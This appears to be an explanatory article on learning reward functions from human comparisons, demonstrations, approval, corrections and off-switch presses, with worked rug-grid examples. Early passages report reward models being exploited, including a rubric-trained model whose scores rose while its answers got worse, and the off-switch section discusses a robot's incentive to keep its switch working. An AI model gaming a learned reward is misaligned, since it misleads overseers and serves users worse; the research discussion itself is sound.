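# Learning reward functions from demonstrations, approval labels and corrections under one formalism

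## Reward learning and the pairwise comparison

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine infers what people want from what they do and how they judge its behaviour. The machine learns a reward function, a rule that gives higher numbers to better behaviour. People can provide evidence about this rule by picking the better of two attempts at a task, performing the task themselves, approving or disapproving a whole attempt, or changing part of what the machine is doing. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes treating all of these as one kind of evidence. In each case, a person chooses an option and tends to favour those that score well under the reward function they have in mind. Picking between two attempts, known as a comparison, is the simplest case and the most common one in the training of language models.

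### Why learn a reward function

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. Its early successes came in domains such as video games, where a designer can write the reward down exactly, but this isn't possible for most tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to express "the table is clean" in those terms. A designer can write a simpler function that roughly tracks whether the table is clean, but a robot that maximises it will often score well without doing what the designer wanted.

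Written criteria for language models have a similar problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model trained against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for a good answer. The model's coverage score on research questions rose from 51.8 to 62.9, and a judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, preferred its answers to those of the original model in 262 of 300 pairs. But on the answers the judge preferred, the trained model passed a check against repetition and unhelpful material only 0–1% of the time, compared with 35–42% for the original. A second judge model did not rate the extra completeness as worth the length.

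Learning the reward from people avoids the need to write it down. This relies on good work usually being easier to recognise than to specify or produce. A person who cannot steer a many-jointed robot through a backflip can still tell which of two attempts looks more like one. However, the learned function is only an estimate, and a machine that optimises it hard enough can exploit its errors too.

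### States, trajectories and beliefs

A robot has to cross a room with a rug in the middle. Its state is its situation at a given moment, here its position. An action is something it can do in that state, such as stepping left. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. When the robot follows a policy, it produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions, such as one walk across the room.

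For a language model, a trajectory is a prompt and the model's response. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the usual set-up treats the whole response as one action with one reward, and that the response does not affect which prompt comes next.

A reward function r assigns a number r(s, a) to each state s and action a. The return of a trajectory τ, also called its reward and written r(τ), is the sum of those numbers along it. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1, but the comparison methods described below mostly omit it. A reward model is a learned estimate of the reward function, usually a neural network.

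The machine does not know which reward function is the true one, so it spreads its belief over several candidates. The prior is the probability it gives each candidate before any feedback arrives. The likelihood is the probability that the person would have given the observed feedback if a particular candidate were true. Multiplying the two and rescaling, so that the results sum to one, gives the posterior, which is the machine's belief after the feedback:

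P(r | feedback) = P(feedback | r) × P(r) / Z

Z is the rescaling constant. The prior is often flat, so the posterior depends mostly on the likelihood, and computing the likelihood requires a model of how people choose.

### The Bradley–Terry model

For comparisons, the usual model of choice comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking items from paired judgments. Each item i has a hidden strength pᵢ greater than zero, and a judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). An item three times as strong as its rival wins three times out of four. Reward learning takes the items to be trajectories and sets each one's strength to exp(β r(τ)), which gives

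P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = exp(β r(τ₁)) / [exp(β r(τ₁)) + exp(β r(τ₂))] = σ(β [r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the better trajectory. At β = 0 the choice is a coin flip, and as β grows the person almost never picks the worse one. With β = 1, a lead of one point in reward wins 73% of the time, a lead of two points 88% and a lead of four points 98%. Christiano and Lambert both write the formula without β, which amounts to setting it to 1. A neural network can absorb any other constant value by stretching its scores.

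Only the difference between the two trajectories' rewards enters the formula. Adding ten points to both rewards does not change the predicted choice, so the comparison carries no information about those ten points.

To fit a reward model r̂ to a set of comparisons, the trainer minimises the cross-entropy loss, a standard penalty for giving low probability to what actually happened:

loss(r̂) = − Σ log σ(r̂(τ_chosen) − r̂(τ_rejected))

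The loss is a sum over all the comparisons. A pair adds 0.127 if the model scores the chosen trajectory two points above the rejected one, 0.693 if it scores them equally, and 2.127 if it scores the chosen one two points below. Each training step therefore raises the chosen trajectory's score relative to the rejected one's, most strongly for the pairs that the model gets most wrong.

Minimising this loss finds the single reward model under which the observed choices were most likely, rather than a posterior over reward models. Jeon and colleagues observe that computing the full posterior often requires too much computation, so practitioners approximate it or settle for the single best fit. When two quite different reward functions explain the data equally well, training returns only one and does not indicate that the other exists.

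### How comparisons became the standard method

Researchers had been training systems on human ratings and rankings for years, mostly on small problems with hand-coded features. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the idea up to deep neural networks.

Their system ran three processes at once. In the first, a policy acted in a simulated environment and trained on the reward model's current predictions. The second cut clips of one to two seconds from the policy's trajectories and showed them in pairs to a person, who marked one as better, called them equal or declined to compare them. The third refitted the reward model to all the answers so far. The reward estimate was the average of several networks, three in most runs, and the system asked about the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random. Under the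 Bradley–Terry choice model, the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero as the difference in reward between the clips grows. People sometimes make mistakes even on obvious pairs, so the researchers adjusted the model to assume a 10% chance that the person answered at random.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games with 5,500 comparisons, though the agent learned a good deal on most of them. It beat the true-reward agent at the driving game Enduro, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking another car. At Qbert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The human-feedback results come from a single run per task, so small differences between them mean little.

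In the more striking demonstration, which had no true reward to compare against, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour. The main experiments each took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, at three to five seconds per answer. The team estimated that an Atari game cost about $36 in labour, at the US minimum wage, and about $25 in computing.

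The researchers chose comparisons over numerical scores because people gave them more consistently. They also tested both formats with artificial feedback, which removes human inconsistency. Comparisons still worked much better on the robotics tasks, where the size of rewards varies a lot, but neither format was reliably better on Atari. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the agent sometimes optimised that part in odd ways. In Pong, it could learn to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

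### Human comparisons in 2026

In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT applied the method to language models that follow instructions. Lambert treats it as the canonical recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI first trained the language model to imitate about 10,000 example answers. It then trained a reward model on human comparisons of responses to 33,000 prompts. Finally, it used reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts to raise the language model's score under that reward model. The standard form of this last step penalizes the language model for moving too far from where it started.

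The basic model of the data has hardly changed since. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives Bradley–Terry as the common model of preference data, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes RLHF as the dominant way to move a pre-trained model towards human goals and values. Some popular methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

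The training recipes around the pairwise comparison have changed. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace a shift from InstructGPT's single pipeline to recipes that rely mainly on large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and then merging their skills into one. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer and return 1 or 0, so no reward model is needed. Even so, Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, reports that models trained this way still use large amounts of RLHF, since no program can check whether an explanation is clear.

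An AI model can also make the comparisons in place of a human. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference judgment costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but have little systematic bias, and that AI judgments are the reverse. Developers still use human judges. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its paid workers. Lambert acknowledges in *Preference Data* that people outside the companies don't know how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from humans.

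Judgments lose detail when they are turned into training data. Some early projects asked workers to rate their preference between two responses on an eight-point scale, from much better to much worse, and then recorded only which response they preferred. The chosen response is also only the better of the two, so both may be wrong or both may be right.

### One comparison about a rug

A small example, adapted from a grid world that Jeon and colleagues use, shows what can be learned from a single comparison. A robot travels to a goal near a rug and has four possible trajectories. It can take the short path straight over the rug (S), clip the rug's corner (M), go the long way round (L) or halt (H). The first three reach the goal. Three candidate reward functions are equally likely at the start, and β is 1.

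| Candidate reward function | S | M | L | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reach the goal and spare the rug | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B: reach the goal fast | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C: spare the rug, goal irrelevant | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A person compares S and L and prefers L. Under A and C, L leads S by two points, so the probability of that answer is σ(2) = 0.881. Under B, L trails S by two points, so the probability is σ(−2) = 0.119. Multiplying each likelihood by the prior of one third and dividing by the sum of the products, 0.627, gives the posterior.

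| Candidate | Prior | L minus S | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.294 | 0.468 |
| B | 0.333 | −2 | 0.119 | 0.040 | 0.063 |
| C | 0.333 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.294 | 0.468 |

One answer makes B very unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because a person who wanted speed would pick L about one time in eight. A second, independent answer of the same kind would lower the probability of B to 0.009.

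A and C remain equally probable, and repeating the same comparison will never change that. Both paths reach the goal, so the reward for reaching it adds the same amount to both scores and cancels. In the reward table, A's scores for S, M and L are C's scores plus two. Any comparison among those three trajectories therefore has the same likelihood under A as under C.

The tie does no harm while the long way (L) is open, since L is a best choice under either candidate. If a chair blocks that route, clipping the corner (M) is best under A and halting (H) is best under C, and the robot has no evidence about which the person would want. A comparison of L with H would help, because L scores two points higher than H under A but the same under C. However, someone would have to think of offering halting as an option. A person who demonstrates the task chooses one path over halting and every other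 path, without anyone having to list the alternatives.

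## Feedback as a choice from a set of options

In both comparisons and demonstrations, a person picks from a set of options and is more likely to pick one that leads to more reward. Jeon and colleagues call this a reward-rational choice.

### The choice set and the grounding function

A designer has to specify two things to write a type of feedback in this form. The first is the choice set C, the options the person chose from. It is explicit for a comparison, since the person sees both trajectories, and implicit for a demonstration, where it contains every trajectory the person could have produced.

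The grounding function ψ maps each option to a trajectory or a probability distribution over trajectories. This is needed because reward functions only score trajectories, and people often give feedback in other forms. For example, ψ can map the sentence "keep off the rug" to trajectories that stay off the rug, which the reward function can then score.

The probability that the person chooses option c* is then

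P(c* | r, C) = exp(β E[r(τ) | τ ~ ψ(c*)]) / Σ exp(β E[r(τ) | τ ~ ψ(c)])

where the sum runs over every option c in C, and E stands for the average reward of the trajectories that ψ assigns to an option. If each option corresponds to a single trajectory, no averaging is necessary:

P(c* | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c)))

This is Boltzmann-rational choice. It supplies the likelihood in the Bayesian update from the previous section.

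For a comparison, C contains two trajectories and ψ maps each to itself. The sum then has two terms, and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

### Where the choice rule comes from

Jeon and colleagues derive the rule from the idea that people "satisfice", the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough. Suppose there are n options with rewards r₁ to rₙ, and the best has reward r_max. A person picks option i with probability pᵢ, and on average falls short of the best reward by a fixed amount ε:

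Σ pᵢ rᵢ = r_max − ε

Many different sets of probabilities satisfy this condition. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the set with the largest entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. Any other set would build in an extra assumption about the person.

1. Attach a multiplier β to the condition on average reward, and a multiplier λ to the condition that the probabilities sum to one. The quantity to maximise is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + β(Σ pᵢ rᵢ − r_max + ε) + λ(Σ pᵢ − 1).
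2. Set its derivative with respect to each pᵢ to zero, which gives −log pᵢ − 1 + β rᵢ + λ = 0.
3. Solve for pᵢ, which gives pᵢ = exp(λ − 1) × exp(β rᵢ).
4. The factor exp(λ − 1) is the same for every option and the probabilities sum to one, so it must equal 1 / Σ exp(β rⱼ). The result is the Boltzmann rule.

The rationality coefficient β is therefore the multiplier on the reward condition, and ε determines its value. As ε shrinks to zero, β goes to infinity. If the person does no better than picking at random, β is 0. If ε is larger still, β is negative, meaning the person tends to pick the worse options.

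In the rug example, suppose a person has candidate A in mind (reach the goal and spare the rug) and chooses among all four trajectories with β = 1. They pick the long way round 61% of the time, the corner 22%, and the short path and halting 8% each. Their average reward is 1.45 out of a possible 2, so the shortfall ε is 0.55. Under candidate C (spare the rug, goal irrelevant), the same β gives an ε of only 0.26. A fixed ε would therefore require a different β for each candidate, but the Bayesian update normally uses one β for all of them.

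Other assumptions lead to the same formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) assumes that a person perceives the value of each option with some random error and picks the one that looks best. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the result is the Boltzmann rule. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, assumes that the ratio between two options' probabilities depends only on the gap in their values. With three or more options, the ratio for a gap of d₁ + d₂ must then equal the ratio for d₁ times the ratio for d₂. Only an exponential function does this while still giving better options higher probabilities.

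None of these derivations is evidence about how people choose. Pitis offers the axioms as a standard for how an artificial agent should choose, and warns that the condition on ratios fails when options resemble each other. Suppose the room has a second long path, one tile over from the first and equally good. For the person with candidate A in mind, the rule's predicted chance of going the long way rises from 61% to 76%, although the person has no new reason to go that way.

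### Faultless choices as inequalities

Dividing the top and bottom of the choice rule by the numerator gives

P(c* | r, C) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(β [r(ψ(c)) − r(ψ(c*))]))

where the sum now covers only the options the person did not choose. As β grows, the term for a worse option shrinks to zero, the term for an equally good option stays at 1, and the term for a better option grows without limit. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, work out what this does to the likelihood. It goes to 1 if the chosen option is the only best one, to 1/k if k options tie for best, and to 0 if any option beats it. The reward functions that survive are those that satisfy

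r(ψ(c*)) ≥ r(ψ(c)) for every c in C

The reward functions consistent with the feedback make up the feasible reward set. In the rug example, preferring the long path over the short one removes B, the candidate that values speed, and leaves A and C.

Inequalities are convenient when the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a trajectory, such as the number of steps on the rug. Each inequality is then linear in the weights and cuts the space of possible weights in half. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) express comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and emergency stops all as constraints of this kind. But a single mistaken answer can permanently rule out the true reward function. With a finite β, a mistake only makes the true function less probable, and later answers can raise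 its probability again.

### Switching the robot off

The idea of learning from an off switch comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In the game, a robot can propose an action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth some amount U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. A rational person presses the switch only if U is negative, so the robot can infer the sign of U from the person's decision.

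Suppose the robot thinks U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 on average, because the person will stop the action exactly when it would do harm. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch working. This depends on the press being related to U, because a robot switched off by lightning would learn nothing about what anyone wants.

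The game has only one move. Jeon and colleagues extend it to whole trajectories, noting that earlier work had not spelled out how to learn a reward from this kind of feedback. The choice set has two options, pressing the switch and doing nothing. Doing nothing grounds to the trajectory the robot was going to complete. Pressing grounds to whatever the robot had done so far, followed by staying in the same place until the time runs out. The likelihood of a press is then

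P(off | r) = σ(β [r(τ_halted) − r(τ_planned)])

Suppose the robot is about to take the short path over the rug (S), and the person switches it off before it moves. This amounts to choosing to halt (H). With equal priors and β = 1, the posterior is as follows.

| Candidate reward function | H minus S | Likelihood of pressing | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reach the goal and spare the rug | 0 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
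| B: reach the goal fast | −2 | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| C: spare the rug, goal irrelevant | 2 | 0.881 | 0.587 |

The press makes C more probable than A, which no comparison among the three paths to the goal could do.

The result is sensitive to the grounding. Suppose a trip takes ten steps, with steps three to five on the rug, and the true reward function subtracts a point for each step spent there. If the person hits the switch at step three, the halted robot stays on the rug for the remaining eight steps and scores −8, whereas it would have scored −3 if it had carried on. The formula gives the press a probability of less than 1% under the true reward function, so the robot would take the press as strong evidence that the person does not mind the rug.

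Ghosal and colleagues avoid this problem with a grounding that ends the trajectory when the person presses, so the robot in the example scores −1 for stopping and −3 for carrying on. Their choice set also contains every possible stopping time, so they have to assume that the person can see the robot's planned path.

Often the person can't see it. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model people who step in and take over from a robot based on what they expect it to do next. In their example, someone watching a robot arm move quickly towards a glass jar is more likely to intervene than if the jar were plastic. The probability of stepping in is

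Φ(value of the person's own action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and c is the effort of intervening. If c is large, people put up with minor errors, and a robot that ignores c will read their patience as approval.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the two-way choice with a model in which the chance of a stop at each step rises with the total amount by which the robot's actions so far have fallen short of the best ones. A stop then means only that the robot has been performing badly, not that standing still would be better than finishing.

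### Six feedback types in one form

The table gives the choice sets and groundings that Jeon and colleagues propose for the main types of feedback.

| Feedback type | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | Each trajectory stands for itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have produced | Each trajectory stands for itself |
| Approval label | Approve or disapprove | Approve: the robot's trajectory. Disapprove: the trajectory the person expected |
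| Correction | Every change the person could have made to the robot's position at that moment | The robot's trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Off switch | Press or do nothing | Press: the trajectory so far, then staying put. Do nothing: the planned trajectory |
| Language | Every instruction the person might have given | All trajectories that fit the instruction, with equal probability |

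The formalism also covers less obvious evidence. A designer who writes a reward function by hand is choosing from all the functions they might have written, and each one grounds to the behaviour it produces in training. The state of a room before the robot arrives is also evidence. If a carpet between the door and the goal is pristine, people have presumably chosen to walk around it.

### Four premises

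The argument for treating all of this as one kind of evidence rests on four premises:

- People's feedback is a choice.
- A designer can say what the options were.
- Each option corresponds to a trajectory or a distribution over trajectories.
- People tend to choose options that lead to more reward.

If all four hold for some type of feedback, the choice rule gives its likelihood.

Describing feedback as a choice assumes only that the person could have done something else and that what they did depended on what they wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes "(almost) all" the types it covers this way. The description fails if someone hits the off switch by accident. Inaction is harder to interpret, since a person who leaves the robot alone may be satisfied or may be looking elsewhere. Korkmaz and Bıyık count inaction as evidence that the robot's actions were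 good enough. With 15 episodes of training data, their method came first or tied for first on four simulated tasks. But the simulated people intervened according to the same model that the method assumes, so the tests did not include distracted people.

Identifying the options is more difficult. Jeon and colleagues recognise that an implicit choice set lets the robot benefit from a search over options that nobody could list, but the robot may be wrong about what the person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because it is the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw a cheaper, larger pack will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The robot can tell that its choice set is wrong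 if a person chooses something it thought impossible, but it can't tell from this purchase, because the pack was already in its choice set.

In the rug example, suppose the person knows only about the short path and the corner, and picks the corner. If the robot knows this too, then with β = 1 the choice is 2.7 times as likely under A as under B. If the robot wrongly believes that the person also considered the long way and halting, the choice is equally likely under both, so it gives the robot no evidence that someone who wants to reach the goal also cares about the rug. The problem also arises outside robotics. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists the assumption of complete knowledge of the available choices as a limitation of the standard model of demonstrations.

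Translating options into trajectories can also require some guesswork, especially for language. Suppose someone could say "avoid the rug", "go to the goal" or "stay put", and says "avoid the rug". Taken literally, the instruction fits both the long way round and halting. Its likelihood is then 0.42 under both A and C, so the robot learns nothing about whether the goal matters. If the robot assumes that the person wants it to go somewhere, only the long way fits, and the likelihood under A rises to 0.67. Ghosal and colleagues observe that when actions have random outcomes, a person giving a demonstration can't choose a whole trajectory in advance, so they treat the demonstration as a series of choices between actions.

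Treating a numerical rating as a choice from a set of options can remove all the information it carries about the reward function. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines the choice set for a rating as one trajectory paired with every possible score, and grounds each pair to that same trajectory. Under the Boltzmann rule, every score is then equally likely whatever the true reward function is. To learn from ratings, a designer has to add a model of how people turn quality into scores.

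The premise that choice tracks reward has attracted the most criticism. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) consider the usual models too simple and call for models that vary by person and context and change over time. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) adds that if the rule can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't be used to infer an unknown reward from behaviour. In a reply to their paper's reviewers, published by NeurIPS, Jeon and colleagues conceded that the assumption is "also wrong, at least when applied naively". They noted that a robot could sometimes detect the failure, because no reward function would explain the person's choices well.

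Researchers have mostly adjusted the rule rather than abandoned it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still calls it the standard model of human decision-making, but gives each answer its own β based on how reliable that answer is likely to be. But a designer with enough freedom over the choice set, the grounding and β can make the formalism fit almost any behaviour, so it makes a testable prediction only once the designer has fixed all three.

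### The reviewers' objection

Reviewers of Jeon and colleagues' paper at NeurIPS 2020 questioned whether it was more than a survey in new notation. One said the best formalisms, like the periodic table, reveal something new by setting things out in the right way, and complained that this one had revealed no new method. Another asked what it allowed researchers to do or think that they couldn't before, and suspected that the field had no unified form because each type of feedback needs its own, more efficient representation. A third pointed out that the framework ignored how much effort each type of feedback takes.

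The authors answered that a person's choice to give one type of feedback and not another is also evidence, an idea that had come out of the formalism. They added a simulation in which a robot learned more from being switched off if it took into account that the person could have corrected it instead. The reviewer who had asked for a new method then recommended acceptance. The meta-review of Jeon and colleagues' paper gives this idea as one reason for the change of mind. The other is that the framework makes it easier to compare existing algorithms and types of feedback.

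The simulation provides modest support, since the simulated people chose their feedback by the same rule that the robot used to interpret it. The paper's treatment of older methods better answers the objection that the formalism is just new notation. The formalism only restates what researchers already had for comparisons, but it supplied a likelihood for the off switch that nobody had written down. It also changed the existing likelihood for the state of a room. The original method adds up the probabilities of all the past trajectories that could have led to that state, while the new version averages their rewards and then applies the exponential. The two generally give different answers, and Jeon and colleagues did not test which is more accurate.

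### The missing algorithm

The reviewer's worry about efficiency has held up better. A designer who has chosen a choice set and a grounding has a formula for the posterior but may have no practical way to compute it, because the denominator of the choice rule is a sum over every option. A robot that can move in four directions has more than a trillion possible sequences of 20 moves. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) can produce 10⁵⁰⁰ different responses of 100 tokens. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) concludes that many of the formalism's models, including the one for demonstrations, are not directly usable for this reason.

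The rescaling constant in the Bayesian update requires a second sum, over every candidate reward function. Baur and colleagues call the problem "doubly intractable" and say that the formalism "does not by itself yield a scalable method" for learning from several types of feedback. Jeon and colleagues kept their experiments small enough to avoid the difficulty. Their robot-arm study used reward functions with three weights and considered 1,371 settings of those weights. Their tests of which type of feedback to request used grids of 25 by 25 squares.

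The first of these sums is easy to compute for comparisons, because it has only two terms however long the trajectories are. A neural network can therefore learn from comparisons by ordinary training, as in the 2017 system that learned to play Atari games. For a demonstration, the sum has a term for every trajectory the person could have produced.

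## Demonstrations as choices among all possible behaviours

In imitation learning, a machine copies what the person demonstrated, so it doesn't need to sum over every trajectory. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to give high probability to the action the person took in each state. Language model developers call the same method supervised fine-tuning, and train the model on example responses one token at a time.

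Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function that would explain the person's behaviour, then trains a policy to earn that reward. This helps when circumstances change. If someone demonstrates the long way round the rug and a chair later blocks it, a robot that has inferred a reward function can score the remaining paths, while one that only copies has no example to follow.

Copying also allows errors to build up. One wrong action can take the policy into a state the demonstrations never covered, where further errors are more likely. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, the bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the loss. Language models have the same problem because they are trained to continue the demonstrator's text but have to continue their own when used.

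### One demonstration about the rug

When a demonstration counts as a single choice, as Jeon and colleagues propose, its likelihood is

P(τ_d | r) = exp(β r(τ_d)) / Σ exp(β r(τ))

where τ_d is the demonstration and the sum runs over every possible trajectory. The rug example has only four. Suppose the person demonstrates the long way round (L), the three candidates start out equally likely and β is 1.

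| Candidate reward function | exp(reward of L) | Sum over S, M, L and H | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reach the goal and spare the rug | 7.389 | 12.107 | 0.610 | 0.559 |
| B: reach the goal fast | 1 | 12.107 | 0.083 | 0.076 |
| C: spare the rug, goal irrelevant | 1 | 2.503 | 0.400 | 0.366 |

The comparison of L with the short path left A and C tied. The demonstration puts A ahead because it is also a choice not to halt. Under C, halting is as good as going round the rug, so a person with C in mind would do each equally often. A second, independent demonstration of L would raise the probability of A to 0.69 and lower that of C to 0.30. Even after one demonstration, a robot that finds the long way blocked has some reason to keep going, because clipping the corner has an average reward of 0.27 under the posterior and halting has 0.

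This extra evidence depends on the person having seen halting as an option. If they assumed the robot had to reach the goal, they were choosing only among S, M and L. The likelihood of L is then 0.665 under both A and C, so the demonstration again favours neither.

### Whole trajectories or single actions

The other likelihood treats a demonstration as a series of choices between actions. Most single actions earn little reward themselves, so this version scores them by where they lead. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. Baur and colleagues write the likelihood as

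P(τ_d | r) = Π [ exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)) ]

where the product runs over the states and actions in the demonstration, and each sum runs over the actions b available in that state.

Ghosal and colleagues use "soft" Q-values, which assume the person will keep choosing noisily. With β = 1 and no discounting, the soft value of a state is V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the average V of the next state. If actions have no random outcomes, this gives the same answer as the whole-trajectory formula. Each action's log-probability is Q(s, a) − V(s). Adding these up along the trajectory cancels the intermediate values and leaves r(τ_d) − V(start), where V(start) is the logarithm of the sum over all trajectories.

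Ordinary Q-values can give a different answer. Suppose the robot first decides whether to set off and then picks a path. With ordinary Q-values, the likelihoods of L become 0.586, 0.079 and 0.333, and the posterior for A is 0.587 instead of 0.559. The ordinary Q-value of setting off depends only on the best path that follows, while the soft Q-value also depends partly on the others.

Random outcomes create a larger disagreement, because the person chooses only the actions, not their outcomes. Suppose the floor beside the rug is slippery. The person can steer the robot round the corner (M) or let it slide. A slide carries it clear of the rug (L) one time in ten and straight across it (S) the other nine. The person lets it slide, and by luck it misses the rug.

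Applied to these three paths, the whole-trajectory formula treats L as the person's choice and makes it 7.4 times as likely under A as under B. But the person chose only to slide. Sliding is worth 0.2 on average under A and 1.8 under B, while the corner is worth 1 under both. The decision to slide is therefore 2.2 times as likely under B as under A, so it favours B, not A. The one-in-ten chance of missing the rug is the same under both candidates, so it does not affect this ratio.

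Jeon and colleagues mention the action-based version in a footnote. The choice between the two versions matters less for a language model writing text, since adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text.

### Approximating the sum

The sum over trajectories is manageable in a small world because many trajectories pass through the same states. On a grid of 25 by 25 squares, a program can work backwards from the last move and store one soft value for each square and time step. For 20 moves, this takes about 50,000 terms. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, uses a recursion of this kind. The recursion requires a list of all the states, which is not possible for a robot arm with continuously varying joints or for a language model.

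For larger problems, it helps that training needs only the gradient of the log-likelihood, the direction in which to adjust the reward model:

gradient = β [∇r(τ_d) − average of ∇r(τ)]

The average is over trajectories drawn from the choice rule under the current reward model. Each update therefore raises the score of the demonstration and lowers the scores of trajectories that the current model makes likely. Once the demonstrations and the sampled trajectories match on average, the terms cancel and learning stops. A policy trained on the current reward, with a bonus for varied choices, can supply these trajectories. Training a new policy after every update would be slow, so most methods alternate between a few steps on the reward model and a few on the policy.

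Importance sampling estimates the sum itself. It draws n trajectories from a known distribution q, divides each exp(β r(τ)) by q(τ), and averages the results. The estimate is poor if the sample misses the trajectories with high reward. In the rug example, suppose q gives each path a probability of one quarter and two draws produce S and H. Under A the estimated sum is 4, but the true sum is 12.1. The estimated likelihood of L is then 1.85, which is impossible for a probability. Jeon and colleagues also list methods that approximate the reward by a simple curve around the demonstration. These replace the sum with a formula, but they can leave out very different routes, such as going round the other side of the rug.

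The action-based likelihood has only one short sum per step, but its Q-values are hard to compute exactly, because that means solving the whole planning problem again for each candidate reward function. Baur and colleagues instead train a Q-value network alongside the reward model and penalise inconsistency between the two.

### When copying already contains a reward

Imitation and inverse reinforcement learning are less distinct for language models than these methods suggest. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of an inverse reinforcement learning method that works with Q-values. A language model uses the Boltzmann rule to turn a score for each possible next token into a probability. If those scores are Q-values, maximising the probability of the demonstrations is the same as finding the Q-values that best explain them.

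Any policy that gives every token some probability is the ideal noisy response to at least one reward function, its own log-probabilities. An unrestricted reward function therefore explains the demonstrations no better than a policy that imitates them. Inverse reinforcement learning adds something beyond imitation when the form of the reward function is restricted, or when the policy is then trained on its own outputs.

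Li and colleagues tested the second possibility. They scored each token by how much more probable it became during the second half of fine-tuning, then trained the fine-tuned model further on that score. Across four models and three sets of prompts, GPT-4o preferred the further-trained model's responses to the fine-tuned model's 55% to 67% of the time. When they used only the fine-tuned model's log-probabilities as the score, the win rate fell to between 40% and 51%. Log-probabilities are never positive, so adding tokens can never raise a response's total score, and the model learns to stop early.

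### Learning rewards from example responses

Example responses are often easier to obtain than comparisons. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) lists noise, cost and privacy among the problems with collecting preferences. Most recent methods for learning from examples alone follow the gradient above, raising the scores of the demonstrations and lowering those of the model's own responses.

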